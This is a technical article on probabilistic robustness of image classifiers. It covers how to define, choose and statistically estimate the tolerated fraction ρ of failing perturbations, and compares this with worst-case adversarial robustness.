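# Probabilistic robustness of classifiers: requiring correct answers on all but a fraction rho of nearby inputs

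## What it means to tolerate a fraction of failing perturbations

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It is probabilistically robust at a given input if it keeps giving the correct label under almost all small changes to that input. Somebody has to choose the largest fraction of changes on which the classifier may fail, such as one in a hundred or one in a million. Most of the research concerns neural networks that label images and changes such as sensor noise, blur or a shift in brightness.

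Networks that label photographs accurately often fail on copies that look the same to a person. For years the standard requirement was that no small change should cause an error, and few networks meet it. *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a well-trained image network for which more than 90% of the regions around test photographs are unsafe at a radius of only 2/255 of the pixel range. A region counts as unsafe whether it has one misclassified point or is full of them, and tolerating a fraction of failures is meant to separate these cases.

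### Clean, average-case and worst-case error

Write h for the classifier, x for an input and y for its correct label. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that h labels correctly. Its complement, the clean error, is

clean error = E[ 1[h(x) ≠ y] ]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E averages over input-label pairs from the data distribution D.

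A perturbation δ is a change added to the input, and the perturbation set Δ contains every change that the requirement covers. Δ is usually a ball, meaning all δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most a radius ε. The norm determines how size is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) used this radius for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

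To speak of average behaviour inside the ball one also needs a perturbation distribution Q, which fixes how likely each change is. The average-case error is then

average-case error = E[ P_{δ∼Q}[h(x + δ) ≠ y] ]

and a tester can estimate it by adding random noise to each test image and counting the mistakes. The worst-case error has no Q in it:

worst-case error = E[ max_{δ∈Δ} 1[h(x + δ) ≠ y] ]

Adversarial robustness at x requires the classifier to be correct for every perturbation δ in the ball around x. A single failing δ counts as a full error, whether random noise would cause a failure in half of all draws or one in a billion. This requirement is right for an opponent who can search the ball for a weak spot. With random perturbations such as rain on a lens, it also penalizes the classifier for failures that will practically never happen.

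### The failing fraction and the tolerance

Between the two lies a requirement on the inner probability of the average-case formula, taken at one input at a time. Call it the failing fraction:

p(x) = P_{δ∼Q}[h(x + δ) ≠ y]

The classifier is (ε, ρ)-probabilistically robust at x if p(x) ≤ ρ, where the tolerance ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the largest failing fraction that the user accepts. With ε = 8/255, uniform noise and ρ = 0.01, for instance, at most one random draw in a hundred may produce a wrong label. Over the whole data distribution the matching error is

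tolerant error = E[ 1[p(x) > ρ] ]

which is the objective that Robey and colleagues set for learning. It counts inputs, as the worst-case error does, but it ignores an input's bad perturbations as long as they are rare enough under Q.

The failing fraction p(x) depends on the classifier, the radius ε and the perturbation distribution Q. Changing Q from uniform to Gaussian noise can change p(x) for the same network and photograph. A claim of probabilistic robustness must therefore state ε, Q and ρ to be complete.

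### Three quantities under one name

Papers attach the name "probabilistic robustness" to three different quantities, all of which derive from p(x).

The most common metric is the value at one input, 1 − p(x). *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) tabulates fifteen lines of work since 2019 by the metric each estimates, and ten estimate this local value. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) follows the same usage and calls p(x) the "probabilistic vulnerability".

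Other papers use "probabilistic robustness" to mean the average of 1 − p(x) over inputs, or average probabilistic robustness. This network-wide measure goes back to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), which contrasts it with the robustness of an individual datapoint. It equals one minus the average-case error, so it is the same as accuracy under random noise.

The third quantity, ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of test inputs whose fraction of failing perturbations is at most ρ. Robey and colleagues introduced it as a "quantile accuracy", and it is the only one of the three that depends on the tolerance ρ.

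A toy test set of four images, A to D, illustrates the differences. The classifier labels all four unperturbed images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 100%. Image A has no failing perturbations.

| Image | Failing fraction p(x) | Value at the input, 1 − p(x) | p(x) ≤ 0.01? | p(x) ≤ 0.05? | Adversarially robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.005 | 0.995 | yes | yes | no |
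| C | 0.02 | 0.98 | no | yes | no |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | no | no | no |
| Whole set | mean 0.156 | average 84.4% | ProbAcc(0.01) = 50% | ProbAcc(0.05) = 75% | 25% |

The average is (1 + 0.995 + 0.98 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.844. A tester could accurately report this classifier as 84.4%, 75%, 50% or 25% robust, depending on the measure, or as 99.5% robust from image B alone. Adversarial accuracy treats B, which fails on one perturbation in two hundred, the same as D, which fails on most of them. The average has the opposite weakness, because D accounts for nearly all of its shortfall. Reducing C's failure rate from 0.02 to 0.005 would raise the average by less than half a percentage point but would raise ProbAcc(0.01) from 50% to 75%.

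Real networks show the same spread. Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without perturbations and measured a clean accuracy of 94.38%, an average accuracy of 91.31% over 100 uniformly random perturbations per image, and a ProbAcc(0.01) of 79.17%. Its accuracy was 1.25% under a PGD attack, which searches iteratively for a perturbation with high loss.

These figures are not generally interchangeable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that adversarial robustness averaged over inputs never exceeds average probabilistic robustness for a distribution inside the same ball. Average probabilistic robustness and ProbAcc(ρ) have no fixed order. If one image in a hundred fails on every perturbation and the others fail on none, the average is 99% and ProbAcc(0.005) is also 99%. If every image instead fails on 1% of its perturbations, the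 average is still 99%, but ProbAcc(0.005) is zero.

Only a weak inference from the average survives. Every input that misses the tolerance adds more than ρ to the total of the failing fractions, so if m is their mean, then

ProbAcc(ρ) ≥ 1 − m/ρ

Guaranteeing a ProbAcc(0.01) of 90% with this bound requires m = 0.001, or an average accuracy of 99.9%. For the toy set, where m = 0.156, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

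It is not always clear which quantity a published figure measures. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines probabilistic robustness at a single input, then reports one percentage per network and type of corruption. For example, a network with 90.68% clean accuracy on images of colorectal tissue scores 40.20% under motion blur. The paper cites an earlier benchmark for the procedure, and that benchmark includes both an average and a ProbAcc. The network is reliable on only about 40% of the images if the figure is a ProbAcc, but might be unreliable on all of them if it is an average.

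### Which inputs count, and against which label

So far, the classifier has labelled all four images in the toy set correctly. Suppose instead that it mislabels D even without perturbation, and that it gives the same wrong label on the 60% of perturbations that fail. At least three conventions exist for handling such an image, and they give averages of 84.4%, 89.4% and 99.2%.

Comparing every answer with the correct label keeps the average at 84.4%. Zhao instead compares each perturbed answer with the network's answer on the clean input. D then scores 0.6, because the network repeats its wrong clean-input answer on 60% of the perturbed copies, and the average rises to 89.4%. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) excludes D and averages over A, B and C, which gives 99.2% and raises ProbAcc(0.01) from two images in four to two in three. For adversarial robustness, the same benchmark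 divides by all test inputs, so its adversarial and probabilistic columns have different denominators.

One argument for dropping misclassified inputs is that a classifier that consistently gives a wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense, and PRBench counts it as an inconsistency that the code of Robey and colleagues keeps them. This argument is sound when robustness is measured against the network's own answer. It has much less force against ProbAcc, where p(x) measures departures from the correct label, so an input that the classifier steadily gets wrong has a failing fraction near 1 and fails the test, as it should. Keeping such inputs lowers the score but makes it cover everything the classifier will meet, while dropping them separates the effect of the perturbations from ordinary mistakes. Both choices are defensible, but a requirement for a deployed system normally needs the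 figure over all inputs, so ProbAcc(ρ) includes misclassified inputs from here on.

### Where the tolerance came from

The idea of tolerating a small probability of failure is older than neural networks. Chance-constrained optimisation, which dates from the late 1950s in operations research, lets a planner facing uncertain demand require that a plan work with probability at least 1 − ρ instead of under every conceivable demand. Control engineers adopted the same relaxation. Smoothed analysis, from the theory of algorithms, judges an algorithm by its running time on slightly randomised versions of hard inputs, because the worst inputs can be so contrived that a small random change makes them easier. Robey and colleagues place their own work in this line and state the premise behind it, that a few rare events account for a disproportionate share of the performance lost by worst-case solutions.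 Whether this holds for classifiers is an empirical question, and they cite findings that adversarial examples occupy regions of small volume. Where that is true, as for image B, tolerating some failures makes the requirement much easier to meet, but it makes no difference for image D.

For neural networks, Wang and colleagues credit the first formal definition to Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Webb and colleagues wanted a replacement for formal verification, which proves that a network has no failing input in some region. Formal verification did not scale to large networks, and if a counterexample exists, it reports only that one exists. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will never be perfect, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe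 to deploy.

Webb and colleagues define robustness using an input model and a property function. The input model is a probability distribution over the inputs of interest, such as a uniform distribution over a ball of radius ε. The property function s(x) is zero or positive exactly where the network misbehaves. For images, it is the largest score of any other label minus the score of the label that the network gave to the clean image. They measure robustness as the probability that s(X) ≥ 0 for X drawn from the input model, which matches p(x) except in the choice of reference label. They observe that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, but their definition sets no threshold for it. In their paper, ρ instead denotes the share of samples that their estimator, multilevel splitting, keeps at each stage.

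A pass mark appeared a few months later, attached to a different probability. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw both the input and its neighbour from the real-world input distribution D and require

P_{x,x′∼D}[ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

The definition requires that, for a random pair of inputs no further apart than δ, the network's outputs differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, except with probability at most ε. Here δ is the radius, ε is the tolerance, and f returns real numbers, such as a probability for each label. Mangal and colleagues wanted a single result for the entire network because guarantees at a few chosen inputs don't cover the others. However, failures may cluster. A network can violate the bound around every member of some rare kind of input and still pass at ε = 0.01, provided that this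 kind supplies fewer than one in a hundred of the close pairs. The condition also doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because two outputs can be close together and still fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Mangal and colleagues described an algorithm for checking the property but had not yet tested it on real networks. Zhao lists the definition under a separate name, probabilistic Lipschitzness, after the mathematical term for a function whose output changes at a bounded rate.

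Huang and colleagues set the threshold at a single input, as the present definition does. They call a classifier "ε-weakened robust" at x for radius r if it answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − ε of the ball's volume, or of its points if the inputs are discrete. This amounts to fixing Q as the uniform distribution. They prefer volume to the radius of the largest error-free ball because in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies near its outer edge, so the largest error-free ball inside a region of correct answers can miss nearly all of it. They also allow a set of acceptable labels instead of one, since a self-driving car that mistakes a car for a truck will still steer around it. Deciding exactly whether the condition holds is intractable for large networks, so they test it statistically.

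Robey and colleagues extended the tolerance from checking classifiers to training them. Their learner searches for the classifier that minimises the tolerant error given above, with any distribution over Δ and with ρ set in advance. They present ρ as an interpretable way to move between ordinary and worst-case training. However, they note that for a general distribution a large ρ does not reproduce the average-case objective. The toy set shows why, since ProbAcc(0.6) is 100% there although the average is 84.4%.

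Huang and colleagues require strictly more than 1 − ε of perturbations to be classified correctly, so an input whose failing fraction exactly equals the tolerance fails their test but passes under ProbAcc. With real-valued noise, this difference hardly ever matters for the true p(x). It can matter for an estimate, because one failure in 100 draws gives a sample fraction of exactly 0.01, which may equal the tolerance.

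The letter ε is more confusing, because some of these papers use it for the perturbation radius and others for the tolerated fraction of failures. "Robust at ε = 0.01" can mean that pixels may change by up to a hundredth of their range, or that up to one perturbation in a hundred may fail.

| Work | What must hold, or what is measured | Radius | Tolerance | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
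| Webb and colleagues | probability of failure at one input | ε | none; ρ is a setting of the estimator | the network's own clean answer |
| Mangal and colleagues | close pairs of inputs have close outputs | δ | ε | none; the two outputs are compared |
| Huang and colleagues | share of the ball's volume with correct answers | r | ε | the correct label |
| Robey and colleagues | failing fraction at most the tolerance | ε | ρ | the correct label |
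| Zhao | value at one input, and its average | γ | none | the network's own clean answer |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRBench | average over inputs, and ProbAcc | γ | ρ | the correct label |
| Wang and colleagues | value at one input, and its average | γ; ε is the perturbation itself | none | the correct label |
| Notation from here on | p(x) ≤ ρ, with δ drawn from Q | ε | ρ | the correct label |

### Losses other than right and wrong

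The failing fraction knows only right and wrong answers. Training needs a finer signal, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label: near zero for a confident correct answer, large for a confident mistake. Robey and colleagues extend the tolerance to any such loss ℓ by means of the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations:

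ρ-ess sup ℓ = inf{ u : P_{δ∼Q}[ℓ(h(x + δ), y) > u] ≤ ρ }

Suppose that image C has 1,000 equally likely perturbations, with a loss of 4.0 on 5 of them, 1.5 on 15 and 0.2 on the other 980. At ρ = 0.01 the calculation is one line:

P[ℓ > 0.2] = 0.02 > 0.01, but P[ℓ > 1.5] = 0.005 ≤ 0.01, so ρ-ess sup ℓ = 1.5

The maximum loss is 4.0 and the mean is 0.24. Raising ρ to 0.02 reduces the value to 0.2, because the definition then ignores all twenty bad perturbations. Lowering ρ to 0.001 increases the value to 4.0. At ρ = 0 the definition gives the ordinary essential supremum, which can differ from the maximum only because it ignores perturbations of total probability zero.

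If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the ρ-essential supremum is 1 when p(x) > ρ and 0 otherwise, so its average over inputs is the tolerant error. For other losses the ρ-essential supremum is awkward to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues train on an upper bound, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, which is 2.75 for image C at ρ = 0.01.

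## Choosing the tolerance rho and reading what it says

The value of ρ in the requirement p(x) ≤ ρ should reflect how much harm a wrong label does and how many chances the classifier has to produce one. Researchers more often choose it by convention or tuning. Robey and colleagues do both, using one set of values to evaluate their networks and another to train them.

### Conventional levels

The paper measures robustness at rho = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and does not tie these values to any application. Shared round numbers help readers compare papers. These values also suit a test with 100 random perturbations per image, where 0.01 corresponds to a single failure. An image whose true failing fraction is 0.001 will show no failures in about nine such tests out of ten.

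The choice of rho can change which classifier looks better. On CIFAR-10, the network that Robey and colleagues trained without perturbations has a higher ProbAcc than a network trained on PGD attacks at rho = 0.1 (86.35% against 83.18%) and at 0.05 (84.20% against 82.90%). At 0.01 the order reverses, to 79.17% against 82.32%. These results are of little help to someone who needs a failure rate of one in 10,000, because the ranking may change again at smaller values of rho. Conventional values are good enough for comparing methods, but copying 0.01 from a research paper into a specification doesn't tie the tolerance to a stated risk.

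### The rho used in training

The training algorithm of Robey and colleagues, which minimises the CVaR bound on the loss, also has a setting called ρ. They chose it by cross-validation, training with values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and keeping the one that scored best on held-out data.

A tolerance of 4 is meaningless as a fraction of perturbations. The algorithm accepts it because ρ enters only as a divisor. For each image the algorithm draws M perturbations with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_M, keeps a threshold α, and trains on

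(1/(ρM)) · Σ max(ℓ_k − α, 0)

When ρ is greater than 1, every update lowers α regardless of the losses. Once α is below every loss, the network trains on the average loss over the noisy copies, scaled by 1/ρ.

Training with larger values of rho tended to give higher ProbAcc. Robey and colleagues call this perhaps surprising and suggest that training may be unstable at small values. Their explanation is plausible because they drew 20 perturbations per image, so the worst 1% is only a fifth of one draw.

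So a network trained at ρ = 0.5 may have a higher ProbAcc(0.01) than one trained at ρ = 0.01. A supplier who reports "trained with ρ = 0.01" is describing an optimiser setting, and the buyer still needs to know ProbAcc at the ρ the application requires. Cross-validation can't choose that ρ, because tuning for ProbAcc requires fixing the evaluation ρ first. From here on, ρ without qualification means the evaluation tolerance.

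### Working back from a failure target

The remaining way to choose ρ starts from the harm that errors could cause. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, set out a procedure and try it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. A team first lists how the system could depart from its intended behaviour and traces the causes and consequences of each departure. In the vehicle, a wrong label that passes from the object detector to the path planner can cause a collision. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR gates to show which combinations of component failures produce the accident. Given a tolerable probability for the accident, the team can work down the tree and assign each component a maximum failure probability. If the classifier can't stay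 below its maximum, engineers retrain it or strengthen another part of the system.

The figure at the top of the tree is hard to obtain. Dong and colleagues argue that existing safety standards do not fit systems with learned components, and they look to general principles instead. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues think average human performance is the most promising benchmark, but they warn that for the underwater vehicle there may be too little data on how often divers and remote operators make mistakes. Their case study sets no numeric target.

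The unit matters as well. Zhao distinguishes systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from systems that run continuously, such as flight control. Engineers rate the former by failures per demand and the latter by failures per unit of time. The failing fraction is a probability per drawn perturbation, so converting it requires a count of draws. If the classifier sees one input n times, each time with a fresh and independent perturbation, and its failing fraction equals ρ, then

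P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^n

At ρ = 0.01 and n = 30 this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Thirty exposures are one second of ordinary video, so a tolerance that sounds strict allows an error in about a quarter of such seconds. Solving for ρ gives the tolerance that a target T permits:

ρ = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n) ≈ T/n

Keeping the 26% down to 1% would take ρ ≈ 0.00034.

An invented shuttle bus shows the whole calculation. Its operator accepts one missed stop sign in 100,000. The bus also carries a map of the signs, which is wrong for one sign in 100, independently of the camera. It misses a sign only if the camera and the map both fail, so the classifier's budget is 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001 per sign. The camera takes 30 frames on each approach. The tolerance per frame then depends on how the software combines the frames and on whether the noise changes between them:

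| What makes the camera miss the sign | Largest ρ if each frame has fresh noise | Largest ρ if one perturbation lasts the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| any one of the 30 frames is wrong | 0.000033 | 0.001 |
| all 30 frames are wrong | 0.79 | 0.001 |

### Noise that persists

Real noise is often correlated between frames, since a raindrop on the lens or low sun lasts for the whole approach. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of errors, which is 0.3 in 30 frames for ρ = 0.01, but it makes the errors cluster in consecutive frames.

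Suppose the lens is wet on 2% of approaches, each frame on those approaches fails independently with probability 1/2, and no frame fails otherwise. The failing fraction over all conditions is still 0.01. The chance of at least one error in 30 frames falls from 26% to about 2%, but the chance that three given consecutive frames all fail rises from one in a million to one in 400.

Assuming independence is therefore safe for the bus that a single wrong frame can mislead, because the chance of any error in n exposures never exceeds nρ, however the noise is correlated. For the bus that combines frames by voting, the same assumption would justify an absurd tolerance of 79%. Its designer should use the last column of the table unless recordings show that errors in successive frames are independent. The reliability measure of Dong and colleagues, the probability of misclassification per random input,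 also assumes that successive inputs are independent.

### How often each input occurs

A tolerance limits errors at one input, whereas a failure target covers everything that the system meets. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, connect the two through the operational profile, which is the software engineer's name for the probability distribution of inputs in actual use. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the failing fraction p_i of each cell and the probability w_i that an input falls into it, and add up:

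overall error = Σ w_i p_i

Each cell has to be small enough that all inputs in it share one correct label. The paper bases the cell size on the smallest distance between differently labelled examples in the data.

The toy images A to D have failing fractions of 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.6. Even with these fractions fixed, the overall error depends heavily on how often inputs like each image occur. If inputs like A make up 60% of use, B 30%, C 9.9% and D 0.1%, the overall error is 0.4%. If the shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, it is 6.3%.

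The weights can also change the estimated error. For a synthetic set of points on a square, Zhao and colleagues estimate an overall error of 0.0030 without the weights and 0.0049 with them. The weighted estimate is higher because errors and data both concentrate near the boundary between the classes. The weights reduce the estimate from 0.107 to 0.037 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and hardly change it for CIFAR-10 (0.238 without, 0.234 with).

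The image figures are rough. They cover only the most probable cells, and they take the operational profile from the data set, although developers usually balance the classes in their training data. The method also labels a cell that contains no examples by a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions, so where the classifier is mostly wrong, its errors are counted as correct answers. The method assumes uniform noise within each cell, which, according to the paper, a safety case would have to justify.

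Inputs that miss the tolerance need a budget too. Let a be the share of inputs in use whose failing fraction is at most ρ. The others may fail on every perturbation, so the tolerance guarantees only that

overall error ≤ aρ + (1 − a)

A CIFAR-10 network trained with Robey and colleagues' method has a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.55%. If the test images represent actual use, the bound is 0.0089 + 0.1145, or about 12%, and nearly all of it comes from the 11.45% of images that miss the tolerance. The network's measured error under random noise is 6.23%, so the bound is loose, but a stricter ρ would not improve it. The bus has a budget of 0.001 per sign, so at least 99.9% of signs would have to meet the tolerance, even if the classifier never misread those signs. None of the networks that Robey and colleagues tested, on any of three data sets, has a ProbAcc(0.01) above 98.54%. A usable requirement must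 therefore specify both the tolerance and the share of inputs that must meet it.

Some errors do more harm than others, so they need separate tolerances. Zhao and colleagues note that if their synthetic points stood for traffic lights, labelling a red light green would endanger people, while labelling a green light red would only cause delay. Measuring the failing fraction separately for each kind of error, and giving each its own ρ, keeps harmless errors from counting toward the limit on dangerous ones.

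### What the tolerance says about an attacker

An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier can try random perturbations until one works. At an input with failing fraction p, this takes 1/p tries on average, which is at least 1/ρ if the input meets the tolerance. For p = 0.001, the chance of success within 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and about 3,000 tries raise it to 95%. An attacker who can also choose the input will look for one whose failing fraction exceeds ρ.

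How much protection 1,000 tries offer depends on how hard each try is to make. A face-recognition gate that locks after five attempts limits an attacker's chance of success to 0.5% at p = 0.001. But someone with a copy of the network can make the 1,000 tries on their own computer and submit only the perturbation that worked. The same arithmetic applies to people who aren't attackers in the ordinary sense, such as a seller who keeps photographing a banned item until an online marketplace's filter accepts it. Each photograph samples a new perturbation, so at p = 0.01 the seller has an even chance of getting one accepted within 69 photographs.

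A small failing fraction does not by itself protect against an attacker who optimises, because the attacker needs only one failing point and a direction that leads towards it. For example, a classifier might have a flat decision boundary and inputs of 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with uniform noise in an ℓ₂ (straight-line distance) ball. If the boundary lies a tenth of the radius away from the input, the failing fraction is about one in 70 million, so random sampling would take some 70 million tries to find a failing point. The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, points straight at the boundary, so the attacker can cross it in one step.

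Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, but experiments by Robey and colleagues show a similar gap. Their network with a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.55% classifies only 0.71% of test images correctly under a PGD attack. So at least 87.8% of the images meet the 1% tolerance but are misclassified under the attack. Their network trained without perturbations has a much lower ProbAcc(0.01) but does slightly better under the attack. A nonzero ρ, however small, gives no lower limit on accuracy against an optimiser.

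### The dispute over tolerated failures

Researchers who favour a tolerance argue that eliminating a small known risk usually isn't worth the extra computation or lost accuracy. Webb and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of formal verification to the problem being NP-hard, which makes an efficient exact method for large networks unlikely. They also object to the usual fallback, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, because it gives little information about how common such perturbations are. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on PGD attacks lowers clean accuracy by ten percentage points, to 84.38%, while their own method keeps 93.82%. On randomly perturbed images, the PGD-trained network has an error rate of 15.85%, compared with 6.23% for theirs, so it is the worse choice if the classifier will face only random noise.

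The same issue arises in deciding how to spend a testing budget. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers waste effort on failing inputs that almost never occur, and should look for "operational" ones, which the system is relatively likely to encounter.

Critics object that ρ measures rarity only under the chosen distribution Q. An adversary does not draw from Q, and will choose the one perturbation in 70 million if it causes an error. Proponents largely accept this. Zhao assigns worst-case robustness to security and malicious settings, and probabilistic robustness to reliability and safety in benign ones. The two sides still disagree about how many uses are benign, and whether anyone knows Q well enough in those that are.

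Even without an adversary, deployment can differ from the noise model Q. For example, a developer may test with random pixel noise and deploy in fog. If no set of perturbations is more than K times as likely in deployment as under Q, the failing fraction in deployment is at most Kρ, which is 10% for ρ = 0.01 and K = 10. If deployment produces changes that Q never does, ρ does not limit the failures on those changes. A worst-case guarantee holds for every distribution inside the ball, so it is valuable even without an adversary, but it does not cover fog that falls outside the ball.

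The proponents are right about uses such as cameras that sort parts on a production line and drones that survey crops. The operator can record the real noise, nobody gains from a wrong label, and multiplying the cost of an error by the number of exposures gives a defensible ρ. The objectors are right about malware detectors, spam and fraud filters, content moderation and face recognition at a locked door, where someone profits from an error and can often test many variants beforehand. A small failing fraction gives little assurance in these cases, and the relevant figure is accuracy under a strong attack.

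A tolerance of zero can be practical for small networks in safety-critical uses. Webb and colleagues describe a standard test problem from verification research, in which a network takes the positions and speeds of two aircraft and picks one of five steering decisions to avoid a collision. Researchers have formally verified networks of this kind, and where they can prove there are no failures, there is little reason to accept rare ones.

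Road signs face both unintentional changes, such as rain, and deliberate ones, such as stickers. A sign classifier therefore needs a tolerance for weather, based on the number of exposures on each approach and the share of signs that must meet that tolerance, and a separate requirement for accuracy under attack.

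## Measuring the failing fraction by random sampling

A tester can estimate the failing fraction p(x) without knowing how the classifier works internally. Each drawn perturbation either produces a wrong label or does not, so the number of failures in n independent draws follows a binomial distribution with failure probability p(x). Exact statistical results for this distribution apply to a network of any size.

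### One input

The tester first fixes the radius ε, the perturbation distribution Q, the number of draws n and a confidence level, usually 95%. They then draw n perturbations independently from Q, run the classifier on each perturbed input and count the wrong labels, k. For uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball, each draw adds a separate random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value. If the code then clips the values to between 0 and 255, Q is no longer quite uniform, and the tester should say so when reporting the result. Three hundred successive frames from one rainy drive are not independent, so they give far less information than 300 independent draws.

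The sample fraction k/n is the obvious estimate of p(x), but it cannot support a claim alone, because 100 draws without a failure would give an estimate of zero. A claim needs an upper bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934, is the value p_U that solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n, and α is one minus the confidence level. The left side is the probability of k failures or fewer when the failing fraction is p_U. At α = 0.05, the bound falls below the true p(x) in at most 5% of repetitions of the whole procedure.

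One failure in 100 draws gives p_U = 0.047, so it does not support a tolerance of 0.01, although the sample fraction is exactly 0.01. Three failures in 1,000 draws give 0.0077, which does. With no failures the equation shrinks to (1 − p_U)^n = α, and requiring p_U ≤ ρ gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ρ)

or about 3/ρ draws at 95% confidence.

| Tolerance ρ | Failure-free draws for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
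|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

For the shuttle bus that a single wrong frame can mislead, checking the tolerance of 0.000033 per frame takes about 90,000 draws per sign. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, report about 0.003 seconds per draw for large image networks. At that speed, checking a tolerance of one in a million takes two and a half hours per image and nearly three years for 10,000 images, so failure rates that small require other estimators.

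The zero-failure test needs few draws, but it rejects many inputs that meet the tolerance. An input with a failing fraction of 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 tolerance, passes 299 draws without a failure only 74% of the time. Larger samples can allow some failures. At most one failure in 473 draws, three in 773 or five in 1,049 also supports p(x) ≤ 0.01 at 95% confidence, and the same input passes the last of these tests almost every time.

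The closer an input lies to the tolerance, the more draws it needs. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, cite the standard approximation for the number:

n ≈ ( z · (√(ρ(1−ρ)) + √(p(1−p))) / (ρ − p) )²

where z = 1.645 if the tester wants a 5% risk of each kind of mistake. For ρ = 0.01 this comes to about 3,100 draws at p = 0.005 and about 102,000 at p = 0.009. No number of draws settles an input whose failing fraction equals the tolerance. A careful report therefore has three categories, for inputs that pass, inputs that fail (the matching lower bound lies above ρ) and inputs that remain undecided.

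Mu and Lim recommend the exact calculation over the Agresti-Coull formula, a normal approximation that earlier work used. Their hypothetical example of two failures in 30 draws does not support this recommendation. They compute an approximate lower bound of 0.0153 on the failing fraction and treat it as evidence that the fraction is at most 0.01. A lower bound above 0.01 is evidence that the fraction is greater than 0.01, and the exact method leads to the same conclusion. A better argument for the exact bound is that a computer finds it instantly, so the approximation saves no time.

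### What 100 draws miss

Robey and colleagues state in their appendix that they drew 100 perturbations per image to compute ProbAcc on MNIST. The appendix gives no separate number for CIFAR-10 or for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but Mu and Lim take the sample size to be 100 in general. With 100 samples and ρ = 0.01, an image passes if the classifier makes at most one error. The table compares this rule with two that give 95% confidence.

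| True failing fraction | At most 1 failure in 100 | No failure in 299 | At most 5 failures in 1,049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 91% | 22% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 19% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An image whose failing fraction is twice the tolerance still passes the 100-draw rule 40% of the time, and one at three times the tolerance passes 19% of the time. The true ProbAcc(0.01) of the four toy images A to D is 50%, but the expected estimate with 100 draws per image is (1 + 0.91 + 0.40 + 0) / 4, or 58%.

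The rule usually produces more false passes than false failures. If the failing fractions in a test set are spread evenly from zero to several percent, the share of images with at most one failure in 100 draws equals, on average, the true ProbAcc at a tolerance of 2/101, about twice the stated tolerance. With 10,000 draws and 100 permitted failures, the equivalent tolerance is 101/10,001, and the bias almost disappears.

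The bias also differs between networks. Loosening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.05 adds five points to the ProbAcc of the CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained without perturbations, which means that many of its images have failing fractions just above the stricter tolerance and could pass by luck. For their PGD-trained network it adds less than one point. The PGD-trained network's reported lead at 0.01 is therefore probably a little too small. This effect is too small to explain the lead of about six points that Robey and colleagues report for their own method.

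### Stopping early

Using a fixed number of draws wastes effort on easy images. If a network mislabels half of the perturbed copies of a photograph, a dozen draws will almost certainly include a mislabeled copy. But the stated confidence no longer holds if the tester looks at the results before deciding whether to continue. For example, an input with a failing fraction of exactly 0.01 passes the 299-draw test 5% of the time, but a tester who repeats a failed test up to four times will pass that input 22% of the time. Sequential tests can stop early and keep the stated confidence because they set the stopping rules in advance and account for every look at the data.

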